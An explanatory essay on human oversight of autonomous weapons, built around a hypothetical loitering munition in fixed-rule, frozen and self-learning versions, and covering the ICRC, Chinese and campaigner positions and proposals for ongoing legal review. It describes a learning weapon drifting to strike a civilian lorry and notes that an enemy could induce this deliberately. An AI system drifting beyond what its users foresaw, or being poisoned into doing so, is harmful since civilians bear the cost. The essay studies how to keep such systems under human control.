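# Human oversight of autonomous weapons and cyber systems: learning systems compared with fixed-rule systems

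## Fixed rules, learning and human supervision: the basic ideas

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that states have not agreed on an official definition. Most working definitions, however, are close to the one given here. Governments have debated such weapons at the United Nations since 2013, now mostly in the Group of Governmental Experts, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and decides by consensus.

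Some autonomous weapons follow rules that engineers wrote, others behave as they do because they were trained on data, and a few designs could keep changing after launch. Part of the debate over human oversight is whether weapons that learn need closer supervision, and whether the supervisor could in practice stop an unlawful attack. The answers depend on where a weapon's responses come from and what a person can still do once the weapon is active, two things that are easily confused.

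All autonomous weapons use sensors to measure something in their surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, and strike when the measurements match a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing their users want to hit. This does not require artificial intelligence. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts landmines as autonomous weapons, along with some systems that defend ships and vehicles against incoming missiles. It does not count weapons that only steer themselves or that lock on to a target a person has already picked.

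Whoever launches an autonomous weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or where, or when. But people do control the mission parameters beforehand: the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Armed forces have mostly kept these narrow. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time, with landmines the main exception.

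### Written rules, frozen training and learning in use

In a fixed-rule system, people write the rules, and the rules stay the same during use. An engineer might specify that a signal counts as a certain type of radar if its frequency lies in a given band and its pulses arrive at a given interval. The system's behaviour can still change when its surroundings change. A landmine, for example, can lie inactive for a month and then explode when something steps on it, though its rule is the same throughout. The rules can also be numerous and complex. Some writers call systems of this kind "automated" and keep "autonomous" for more complex ones. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, think a clear-cut line between the two words is perhaps futile, and here it would mislead, because a fixed-rule weapon can be fully autonomous.

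A frozen learned system is one that engineers train on examples and then leave unchanged. For many recognition tasks, nobody can write a rule that works, because no list of measurements captures what a lorry looks like from every angle and in every light. Engineers instead build a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and feed it examples for which they know the right answer. After each batch, a training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the function's answers closer to the right ones. If *x* stands for an image and *θ* for the parameters, the function *f*(*x*, *θ*) might give a score between 0 and 1 for how well the image fits a category such as "radar vehicle". When the results satisfy the engineers, they stop the training and *θ* stays fixed, so only *x* varies when the system is in use.

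A system that learns in operation keeps changing its parameters, *θ*, by itself after activation. It adjusts them slightly with each new experience, using some indication of the right answer, so the function at the end of a mission differs slightly from the one people tested beforehand. The system usually keeps the goal its designers set but changes how it reaches that goal. The term "adaptive" is best reserved for these systems.

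A rough way to tell the two kinds of learned system apart is to run the same image through the classifier (the part of the software that sorts images into categories) at the start and end of a mission. A frozen classifier will ordinarily give the same score both times, whether or not the score is right. A classifier that learns in operation may give different scores, depending on what happened in between.

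A weapon that uses machine learning does not necessarily learn in operation. Machine learning is a way of making software, and in a frozen system the learning ends before launch. Bode and Watts adopt a definition that blurs this distinction by mentioning adaptation to the environment and training on data in the same phrase. They also report that STM, a Turkish defence company, once advertised its Kargu-2 munition as having "machine learning algorithms", which could describe either a frozen classifier or one that changes in flight. The ICRC is more careful and singles out weapons in which machine learning allows the functioning to change after activation. Bode and Watts quote the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who describes self-adjustment during a mission as a technique that is gaining favour and warns that systems that use it may acquire behaviours that nobody has tested.

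Between missions, a manufacturer can retrain the classifier on recordings from the field and load the new version into the weapon. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testers to confirm that the algorithms of weapons with AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". A weapon that receives such updates still counts as frozen, because its parameters don't change while it operates and people have a chance to test each new version. If the updates came every night and nobody had time to test them, there would be little practical difference between this and learning in operation.

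### A radar-hunting munition in three versions

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It circles over an area until its sensors detect a target, then crashes into it and explodes. Manufacturers developed the first ones in the 1980s and early 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. Crews can move these radars, so an attacker often knows that one is in the area but not exactly where.

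Suppose an armed force owns a munition of this kind in three versions. Each flies to a search area that people have marked on a map, stays there for a limited time and can strike only once, because the strike destroys it. The versions differ in how they recognise a radar.

Version A carries a seeker, a sensor that picks up radar signals and measures where they come from. Its software compares each signal with a library of known enemy radars that engineers stored before launch, and a match triggers the attack. The library does not change in flight. Version A closely resembles the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), in its brochure *HARPY* (2025), calls a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI also advertises that armed forces can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. According to Bode and Watts, the company gives it an endurance of nine hours,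 which leaves ample time for the situation on the ground to change. They add that it remains unclear whether any armed force has fielded such systems in an autonomous mode, so the Harpy is better evidence of what a fixed-rule weapon can do than of how commanders use one.

Version B has a camera as well as the seeker. Engineers trained an image classifier on a large set of labelled pictures of radar vehicles and other things, then froze it. The munition attacks when the classifier's score for "radar vehicle" passes a threshold the engineers chose, say 0.95. Because the trigger is now an image, version B can hit a radar that its crew has switched off, which version A cannot find. Janes reports in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* that IAI's Mini Harpy already combines homing on radar emissions with camera guidance by a human operator. IAI says it can strike targets whether or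 not they emit signals. The Mini Harpy is an example of version B's combination of sensors, but not of its trained classifier.

Version C is identical to version B at launch. In flight, whenever the seeker picks up a signal that matches the library, the software treats the camera's picture of the source as a new example of a radar and adjusts the classifier's parameters. If the enemy has covered its radars with an unfamiliar kind of netting, version C may learn to recognise them, while version B would keep missing them. But if an ordinary lorry is parked in front of the radar when the camera takes its picture, the same process may adjust the classifier in a way nobody intended.

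### What a person can do

How closely people oversee the munition is a separate choice, and in principle each version can fly under any of the arrangements below.

Under approval, a person must authorise each attack before it happens. People often call this having a human "in the loop". The munition detects something that matches its target profile, sends the operator the picture or signal data by radio, and keeps circling. It does not attack if the operator does nothing. The operator can compare the data with a map, consult an intelligence officer, ask for another look or refuse.

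Under supervision, or with a human "on the loop", the munition attacks unless a person stops it. The operator watches the same data and can abort the attack, which the industry calls a "wave-off", but must do so before the munition strikes. The operator therefore acts as a fail-safe who is meant to notice and stop an unlawful or mistaken attack. This requires information about the target, enough time to understand it, and a working link to the munition.

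Without supervision, nobody can intervene after launch. People still decide whether to launch, which target profile to load and what mission parameters to set, and they can build in a timer that disarms the weapon. Armed forces have reasons to want unsupervised weapons. As Boulanin and colleagues point out, autonomous weapons can operate where communications are unavailable and react faster than a person could.

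The US Department of Defense draws similar distinctions in its directive. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so loading a library of radar types into version A does not amount to selecting a target. An "operator-supervised" weapon is designed to let operators intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It is still an autonomous weapon, whereas a munition that waits for approval of each target is not. On this reading, version A becomes an autonomous weapon when its users stop requiring approval for each target, even if its software stays the same.

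Writers define the loop phrases differently. In Bode and Watts's scheme, a human who approves a target that the system has found is "on the loop", while many others would say "in the loop". It is safer to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Bode and Watts also find that manufacturers advertise most existing loitering munitions as requiring human approval, with a two-way data link and the ability to abort. But the arrangement can vary within a single product, as IAI offers the Mini Harpy both as "fully autonomous" and with a person in the loop.

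An autonomous cyber system is software that, once activated, chooses and carries out actions in computer networks, such as blocking traffic or breaking into a machine, without a person authorising each one. Like an autonomous weapon, it can follow fixed rules, apply what it learned in training without learning further, or keep learning during operation. People can approve its actions, supervise them or leave the system to run on its own.

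### The legal rules

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and customary law. The debate over autonomous weapons is mainly about IHL's rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, and about the duty to review new weapons.

Distinction means that parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless are also protected. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An air-defence radar generally meets this test by its nature. A hotel may meet it while troops are staying there, but no longer does once they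 have left and it serves no other military purpose. The obvious danger with the radar hunter is that it will attack a civilian radar, such as one at an airport, whose signal or shape fits the target profile.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test is based on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not simply on the results. Its outcome can differ for two identical radars if one stands on an empty hill and the other beside a block of flats.

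The rule on precautions requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, to spare civilians. They must try to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate, they must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. A school bus that stops next to the radar while the munition is circling would trigger this duty, although lawyers disagree about whether the duty requires a weapon that someone can still stop.

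When a state party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. A weapon is unlawful in itself if its users, however careful, cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Department of Defense also requires legal reviews of its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

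### Where the views part

Whenever people apply these rules to a weapon, its reliability and predictability come up. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it was designed to do. Predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do, and with what effects, in the place where they use it. Version A might home in on matching signals every time and still produce a result that nobody foresaw, because the enemy had moved a radar into the courtyard of a clinic. Bode and Watts accordingly treat predictability as partly a feature of the technology but more fundamentally a feature of how it interacts with its surroundings.

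People also disagree about what kind of law IHL is. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings. On the first, only effects matter, so armed forces may use any combination of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. This is partly why people who accept the same rules reach different conclusions about oversight.

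Some would ban weapons that learn in operation. The ICRC's proposed prohibition of unpredictable autonomous weapons would largely do this. Others would allow such learning if monitoring and human intervention increase with how much the system can change. Those with a more permissive view, close to the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", would let whoever deploys the weapon decide the form of oversight. And some would base oversight on the circumstances of use and the likely effects of an attack, regardless of the weapon's type of software.

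## The case for prohibiting weapons that learn in operation

The ICRC, which has asked states for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021, makes the fullest argument for a ban. It set out its legal reasoning in a position paper in October 2025 and reissued the paper with an executive summary in an edition dated December 2025. The argument is against unpredictable weapons in general. It treats learning in operation as one of the main reasons a weapon might be unpredictable, and it is strongest when applied to weapons that learn this way.

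### From foresight to "blind firing"

The ICRC's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they cannot hand that judgement to a machine.
2. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target, time or place of a strike. Since the weapon needs nobody after activation, they must make the judgement before it.
3. They must therefore make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes that they can reasonably foresee.
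4. To do this, they must be able to predict the weapon's effects with reasonable certainty, which means understanding its sensors, its target profile and the ways it can go wrong.
5. A weapon whose functioning changes after activation can apply force in circumstances and in ways that its user did not foresee.
6. Users who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit those effects as the law requires. Customary law prohibits such weapons as indiscriminate by nature.

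The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon is "tantamount to blind firing" if people cannot understand, predict or explain its output. A soldier who shoots over a wall without looking may hit an enemy, but he had no grounds to expect that, and a lucky hit does not make the shot lawful. The ICRC says the concern is greater if the weapon learns after activation.

The classifier's score, *f*(*x*, *θ*), depends on its parameters, *θ*. If these are frozen, the user needs to know whether anything in the area other than a lawful target would reach the threshold for an attack, say 0.95. Tests can help answer this because the tested classifier is the one the munition uses. If the munition learns, its parameters at time *t*, *θ*ₜ, depend on everything it has sensed so far. The user then needs an answer for every *θ*ₜ that the mission could produce, and most of those classifiers did not exist during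 testing.

The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it, but concedes that lawyers disagree. It points out that the treaty rules on mines already apply several duties when someone lays the mine. If an attack began only when the munition committed to a target, a supervisor watching the video could make the legal judgement then. The case for prohibition could still hold, however. The ICRC accepts that attackers must keep checking during an attack and cancel it if necessary, and it need only add that they must also have had grounds for launching.

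Another objection is that soldiers also learn and are not fully predictable, yet commanders deploy them. Under the first premise, soldiers differ because they are themselves bound by IHL and can judge a target when they see it, whereas a munition can only compare measurements with a profile.

### The argument applied to the three munitions

Version A, the radar hunter with a fixed library, can pass this test. Before launch, its user can check which signals are in the library and whether anything civilian in the search area, such as an airport radar, emits a matching one. The enemy may still move a radar next to a clinic, and the user has to allow for that if it is foreseeable. But the kinds of signal that trigger the munition will not change after launch.

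It is harder to say whether a prohibition should cover version B, whose image classifier is frozen. A frozen classifier can still be opaque, in that nobody can say what else would score above 0.95. The ICRC objects to any such "black box" weapon whose opacity stops reviewers or users from predicting its output. The position paper is inconsistent about which weapons this includes. The executive summary gives the example of machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation, but the closing recommendations list weapons "which incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable, which would include version B. By the paper's own reasoning, whether version B is prohibited should depend on how well its tests show what it will attack.

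The argument applies most strongly to version C, which retrains its classifier in flight. Suppose it scores an ordinary lorry at 0.40 at launch, then learns from pictures of several radars with lorries parked in front of them. Some hours later a similar lorry scores 0.96, and the munition attacks it while a family is driving it out of the area. The user had checked for civilian radars beforehand and correctly found none, but that check was no longer enough because the munition could now attack lorries too. An enemy who knew how version C learned could also cause this error deliberately. The ICRC regards hacking and deception as reasons why autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

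The prohibition would not cover version C's software in a munition that needs human approval for each strike, because such a munition is not an autonomous weapon, though one that people only supervise is.

### Swarms and probability

The ICRC extends the argument to swarms, which are groups of munitions or drones that coordinate among themselves. Complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed into any one member. People can then describe the swarm's actions only as probability distributions that depend on the conditions they expect it to meet. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on this basis, and concludes that such swarms would likely be indiscriminate by nature if they rely on machine learning.

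Taken literally, this proves too much. Artillery shells scatter around the point of aim, and gunners know where they will land only as a matter of probability. Few lawyers would call artillery unlawful for that reason alone, and the ICRC itself asks elsewhere only for a reasonable degree of certainty. A more charitable reading starts from the way one would calculate the risk:

*P*(unlawful strike) = Σ *P*(unlawful strike | *e*) × *P*(*e*)

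Here *e* stands for a possible environment, and the sum runs over all of them. Gunners have measured how their shells scatter, and they choose the point of aim. With a swarm, testers know the first factor only for the environments they tested, and the commander has to guess the second. The enemy can choose an environment that nobody tested. If the weapon also learns, the first factor changes during the mission. The resulting figure may therefore look precise but rest mostly on guesswork.

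On this reading, the problem is the lack of good evidence for the probabilities, so a well-tested swarm in a closed area might be acceptable. The ICRC's wording would probably still rule it out.

### Limits and supervision for predictable weapons

The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. It doubts that a generalised target profile can reliably detect when a soldier is surrendering or wounded. For the remaining weapons, which are predictable and aimed only at objects, it asks for limits and supervision.

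Armed forces could use permitted autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because the legal status of these objects is less likely to change between launch and strike than that of a requisitioned lorry. The rules would limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many times it can attack, and would confine it to situations without civilians or civilian objects. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it. Where this is not feasible, the weapon would have to be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

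These conditions are demanding, and version A would fail them over most towns, but they permit use where they are met. The ICRC would ban unpredictable weapons however closely they are monitored. It therefore disagrees with those who would respond to learning with more supervision. A supervisor can help with the uncertainty that remains after a reasonable forecast, but the user of an unpredictable weapon has no reasonable forecast. An operator watching version C might still notice the family's lorry and call off its attack. The value of that safeguard depends on how well operators perform, but on the ICRC's view it would not justify launching the weapon.

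### China's criterion of "evolution"

China also treats learning as a mark of an unacceptable weapon, though its ban would be much narrower. It first listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons in a position paper of April 2018, which Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) presents nearly the same five as basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

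- lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- impossibility of termination once the weapon has started;
- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that the device learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

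The evolution criterion resembles the Red Cross argument because it concerns learning whose results people did not expect. A weapon that adjusted itself only in foreseen ways would presumably not meet the criterion. China also encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

But the proposed ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics. In July 2022 Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) reports that China insisted that the five belong together. A weapon with a working off switch therefore falls outside the definition, as Kania noted of the 2018 version. Version C is outside it in any case, because it looks for radars and does not kill regardless of target. It is hard to think of a weapon with all five characteristics that an armed force would want. Such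 a weapon would already be unlawful, since IHL forbids indiscriminate attacks.

China calls a weapon acceptable if it always remains under human control and people can suspend it at any time. Under China's definitions, many weapons would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable. Version A without a data link is one example. Nobody can recall it, so it is not acceptable, but it does not learn, so it is not unacceptable either.

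Some observers suspect that China deliberately defines autonomous weapons narrowly. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. Kania notes that China's air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day China announced this position. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, stress that China's repeated support for a ban is only part of its position. The Chinese delegates quoted in *China’s position on autonomous weapons* do not accept that the definition is narrow, because they think rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight. China says it avoids general prohibitions because autonomy in some steps of an attack need not have indiscriminate effects,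 so a broad ban could weaken legitimate defence.

China's *Working paper* (2025) supports further talks and does not repeat the five characteristics. The evolution criterion therefore gives modest support to a ban. China, a major military power, has accepted that learning can help make a weapon unacceptable, but it has not proposed banning weapons on the grounds that they learn.

Austria expressed the same worry more directly in 2022. It raised the possibility that self-learning systems could stop following their intended programmes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 5*, and argued that no armed force wants weapons it cannot control. If that is right, armed forces would lose little from a ban, though it might not prevent much either.

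### The campaigners' case

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the others, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports. In *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), Wareham of Human Rights Watch, speaking for the coalition, urged states to agree on an acceptable level of human control and prohibit weapons that fall below it.

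Learning matters to the case made in Wareham's statement and Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) as one way people can lose control, though neither singles it out. According to Acheson, the coalition's measures for ensuring control include understanding the system and limiting its targets, duration and area of operation. Version C undermines at least two of these measures, because the types of target can drift and the user no longer fully understands the classifier.

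The campaigners' case also rests on human dignity, so it doesn't depend entirely on compliance with international humanitarian law. Stop Killer Robots complains that diplomats increasingly discuss compliance and may play down the wider importance of human control over force. Evidence that a learning weapon broke the law less often than soldiers do would weaken a purely legal argument more than one based on dignity. The coalition would find a predictable fixed-rule weapon that targeted people just as unacceptable as one that learns.

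It is hard to say how much human control is enough, and a state can endorse human control yet support a ban that would cover almost no weapons. France, for example, would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The campaign group Article 36 calls this boundary "fantastical and unhelpful", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 2*.

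### Indiscriminate by nature, or only in some uses?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that weapons with unforeseeable effects are already unlawful, and it proposes a new treaty that would say so expressly. The first claim depends on what "by nature" means. According to the ICRC, a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Under a more permissive reading, a weapon would be unlawful only if nobody could use it lawfully anywhere. The Group of Governmental Experts did not settle which reading is correct in 2023. Its main conclusion was that states must not use autonomous weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance" with international humanitarian law (quoted in Moyes, 2023, *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*).

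Suppose an armed force sends version C over a fenced enemy training ground that contains radars and no civilians, with a timer that disarms it after twenty minutes. Whatever the munition learns, there is nothing civilian for it to hit. On the permissive reading, this one case shows that version C is not indiscriminate by nature. On the ICRC's reading, the weapon's intended use matters, so this case is irrelevant if armed forces expect to use version C for hours over inhabited country.

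Either way, unpredictability looks more like a relation between a weapon and its use than a fixed property of the weapon. The ICRC partly accepts this. It says only that such weapons are "likely" indiscriminate, and its proposed ban covers weapons that are unpredictable because of their design or how and where people use them. It also argues that users who cannot sufficiently foresee a weapon's effects in the circumstances are making an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon is not unlawful in itself. This argument does not depend on unpredictability being a fixed property of the weapon, and I think it is the sounder one on the ICRC's own premises. It would rule out most missions for which anyone would want version C.

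Its practical weakness is that the people who want to use the weapon make the judgement case by case, which is the best reason for a treaty. States can prohibit a weapon even though some of its uses would be lawful, and they have done so before. They restricted landmines in 1980 and 1996, and in 1997 most of them decided that this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The ICRC thinks prohibitions work best before armed forces have the weapon, because nobody has to give it up, as with blinding lasers. These parallels are imperfect because the ban on mines followed a long record of civilian casualties and the effects of a blinding laser were clear in advance, whereas the effects of learning in operation depend heavily on its design.

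Russia and the United Kingdom reject the need for new law. In the 2022 talks that Acheson describes, Russia denied that autonomous weapons are unusual enough to justify special restrictions, and the United Kingdom proposed a manual on applying the existing rules. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what those rules require, and the dispute over "by nature" supports this. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Convention's parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The Red Cross regretted this and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

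### Learning that only steadies flight or aim

Some learning in operation concerns flight control rather than targets. An adaptive autopilot might learn during a flight how to compensate for a crosswind or a damaged wing. A guided missile with such an autopilot raises no problem, because it falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

It is less clear whether the proposed ban covers version A with the same autopilot. Version A still selects its own target and so remains an autonomous weapon, and the ban refers to the "functioning and effects" of the whole system. Read literally, the ban could make version A unlawful because it learns to fly level, which would be hard to defend. The ICRC draws a more useful line in its discussion of legal review, where it asks for a new review if learning affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. Under that standard, version C's classifier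 would need a new review, but the autopilot normally would not.

Learning that adjusts aim falls in between. The ICRC lists strike accuracy among the factors that determine whether people can direct a weapon as the law requires. Nearby civilians are safer if learning brings the munition down two metres from the radar instead of five. But if it can also shift the impact thirty metres to one side, and the radar stands beside a block of flats, it can change who is likely to die even though the target is the same. Even an autopilot can have this effect if it learns to save fuel and carries the munition into an area its user thought was out of range.

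It would therefore make sense to base any exemption on what the learning can change. If engineers can show that the learning cannot affect which object the munition strikes, or materially worsen the location, timing or force of the strike, the Red Cross argument gives no reason to prohibit it. Calling the learning component an autopilot is not enough to show this.

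## The case for allowing learning under stricter oversight

If the danger of learning depends on what it can change, a ban on every weapon that learns which targets to attack may be broader than necessary. An armed force could instead limit what the weapon can learn, check what it has learned and withdraw the weapon if the results look wrong. People who take this view accept much of the ICRC's reasoning about foresight, but they would respond to unpredictability with checks that become stricter as the legal risk from learning rises.

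*Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, sets out a detailed legal version of this view. It concerns the review that Article 36 requires for new weapons, and uses "in situ learning" to mean learning during operation.

### Reviews that look ahead

Article 36 does not mention any particular technology, so the obvious course would be to review a learning weapon once, before use, like any other weapon. This is manageable for version A, whose signal library is fixed. Version C retrains its image classifier in flight, so its reviewers would have to predict everything it might encounter that could change the classifier, work out the effect of each change, and confirm that all the resulting behaviour would be lawful. The paper concludes that this may be technically infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems,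 because there are too many combinations of events to test.

Reviewers normally ask whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, and leave distinction and proportionality to the commander who uses it. The article argues that once a weapon selects its own targets, reviewers must also ask whether it allows its users to comply with those rules. Lawyers have not settled how well such a weapon must perform. International judges have referred to a "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, and at least two states tell their soldiers to have "reasonable certainty", but it is unclear whether either standard makes sense for software. A weapon that learns must continue to meet whatever standard applies.

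Many writers would continue reviewing a learning system after deployment. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021), Vestner and Rossi describe growing support for "runtime verification". Regulators would first certify a system for a limited set of scenarios, while admitting that their tests were incomplete. Developers would then monitor the system in use and report to the regulators, who could re-evaluate it and order corrections. Vestner and Rossi think commanders would want this too, since no commander would give critical functions to a system outside their control. The law offers some support. The ICRC and the states known to conduct reviews generally treat a weapon as new if someone has modified it in a legally significant way, and according to the 2023 article, there is no reason why this should not apply when the weapon has modified itself.

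But a review that looks only at what has already happened comes too late, because Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield. If version C learned to attack lorries on Monday and the reviewers examined it on Friday, it would have flown for four days with behaviour that nobody had approved. The paper proposes that each review, including the one before deployment, must cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review.

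In symbols, let *L* be the set of parameter values with which the weapon would be lawful in its intended use, and let *R*(*θ*, *n*) be the set of values it could reach from its present parameters, *θ*, in *n* further updates. The condition at each review is then

*R*(*θ*, *n*) ⊆ *L*

where *n* is the number of updates before the next review. A review that looks only backwards checks whether *θ* itself is in *L*. A single review before use has to let *n* run to the end of the weapon's life, which makes *R* enormous. Repeated reviews keep *n* small, and engineers can shrink *R* further by restricting what each update may change.

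This brings the view closer to the ICRC's. Anyone who launched a weapon that met the condition would have a forecast of its behaviour, which the ICRC says a user must have. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether reviewers can know *R* well enough. The article requires them to be "sufficiently certain" but does not specify how certain that is.

Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the law does not require continuous review, and that a state must review a weapon again only after a material change. Software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if someone modifies it to pursue attackers into theirs, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Vestner and Borgesano likewise suggest borrowing a test from the law of cyber operations, under which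 "significant" changes trigger a review and "minor" ones do not. They add that states must apply greater diligence to systems that learn. I doubt that Buchan's rule would save much work with version C, because engineers know when they have modified a weapon, but someone has to monitor a weapon that modifies itself to notice a material change.

### Better aim or new risk

The 2023 article distinguishes optimisation from modification in an attempt to identify which learning matters. A weapon optimises when it finds better ways to achieve the same goal. The article's example is a system built to locate and shoot targets that learns to aim slightly ahead of moving ones. Its task is unchanged, but it shoots more accurately.

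A fixed goal is not enough to make learning safe, however. When version C attacks a family's lorry because its classifier has drifted, its goal is still to destroy radars. The article therefore adds a legal condition. Learning counts as optimisation, and so needs no new review, only if it does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. The locate-and-shoot system must not learn to engage targets closer to civilians than its reviewers had assumed, even if this would destroy more targets. If learning increases the risk to civilians or creates a different kind of risk, people must reassess whether they are taking all feasible precautions in their choice of weapon.

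This distinction is right, but a machine cannot easily apply it. A munition can measure its distance from a building on a stored map, but it has no sensor for legal risk, and whether an extra ten metres matters may depend on who is in the building. Engineers would have to pick measurable signs of increased risk and accept that these signs will miss some cases.

William Boothby, a weapons law specialist quoted in the article, offers a simpler rule. It seems acceptable to him for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and other protected persons or objects more reliably, but not to learn in ways that let it loosen "pre-set constraints that reflect targeting law". For cases in between, he would have testers establish exactly how the learning is limited and whether every possible result would comply with the law.

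Engineers could build a strict form of this rule into version C by keeping a copy of the classifier as it was at launch and requiring both copies to agree before an attack:

*f*(*x*, *θ*₀) ≥ 0.95 and *f*(*x*, *θ*ₜ) ≥ 0.95

Here *θ*₀ stands for the parameters at launch and *θ*ₜ for the current ones. The learned classifier can now block an attack but never add one, so version C cannot strike anything that the frozen version B would not have struck given the same image. It might still reject a real radar and then strike something else that both copies misclassify as a radar, but testers could have found that error before launch.

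Version C learns in order to recognise radars under unfamiliar netting, but the launch copy would veto attacks on those radars. A supporter of learning could reply that the law limits attacks to military objectives, and that a radar under a net is still one. That seems correct. But learning to recognise it widens the range of pictures that can trigger an attack, which puts it in Boothby's middle category, where acceptability depends on the tests.

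### Controls besides the review

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, set out what people can control besides the software. They drew on a workshop in 2019, where experts disagreed about whether better technology could eventually reduce the need for human control but agreed on three minimum kinds:

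- limits on the weapon, such as its types of target, area, duration and effects, with a way to deactivate it;
- limits on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out with barriers and warnings;
- human supervision, with the ability to intervene.

According to the report, most uses will probably need all three controls, in a mix that depends on the weapon, the place and the operators. If one control is weak, the others must be stronger. For example, if an enemy can jam the radio link and cut off the supervisor, the weapon itself needs tighter limits and a mechanism that stops it when something goes wrong. A complex learning system is also harder to supervise, so it needs stricter limits on where and for how long people use it.

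Supervision can also require many people. The report cites a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to run a group of robots safely:

*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1

*N*ᵥ is the number of vehicles, *N*ₚ is the number of payloads they carry, and the last person is a safety officer. If each munition counts as one vehicle with one payload, a single munition needs three people and a group of twelve needs twenty-five. An armed force that bought autonomous munitions to reduce staffing would find these numbers unattractive.

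The framework does not show that these controls are enough for a weapon that learns. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues mention that some people call such weapons "unpredictable by design", and they leave open whether a user could be reasonably certain of their effects. They also insist that earlier decisions cannot replace control at the point of use, so even a thorough legal review would be only part of the oversight.

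### Hua's case against mandatory override

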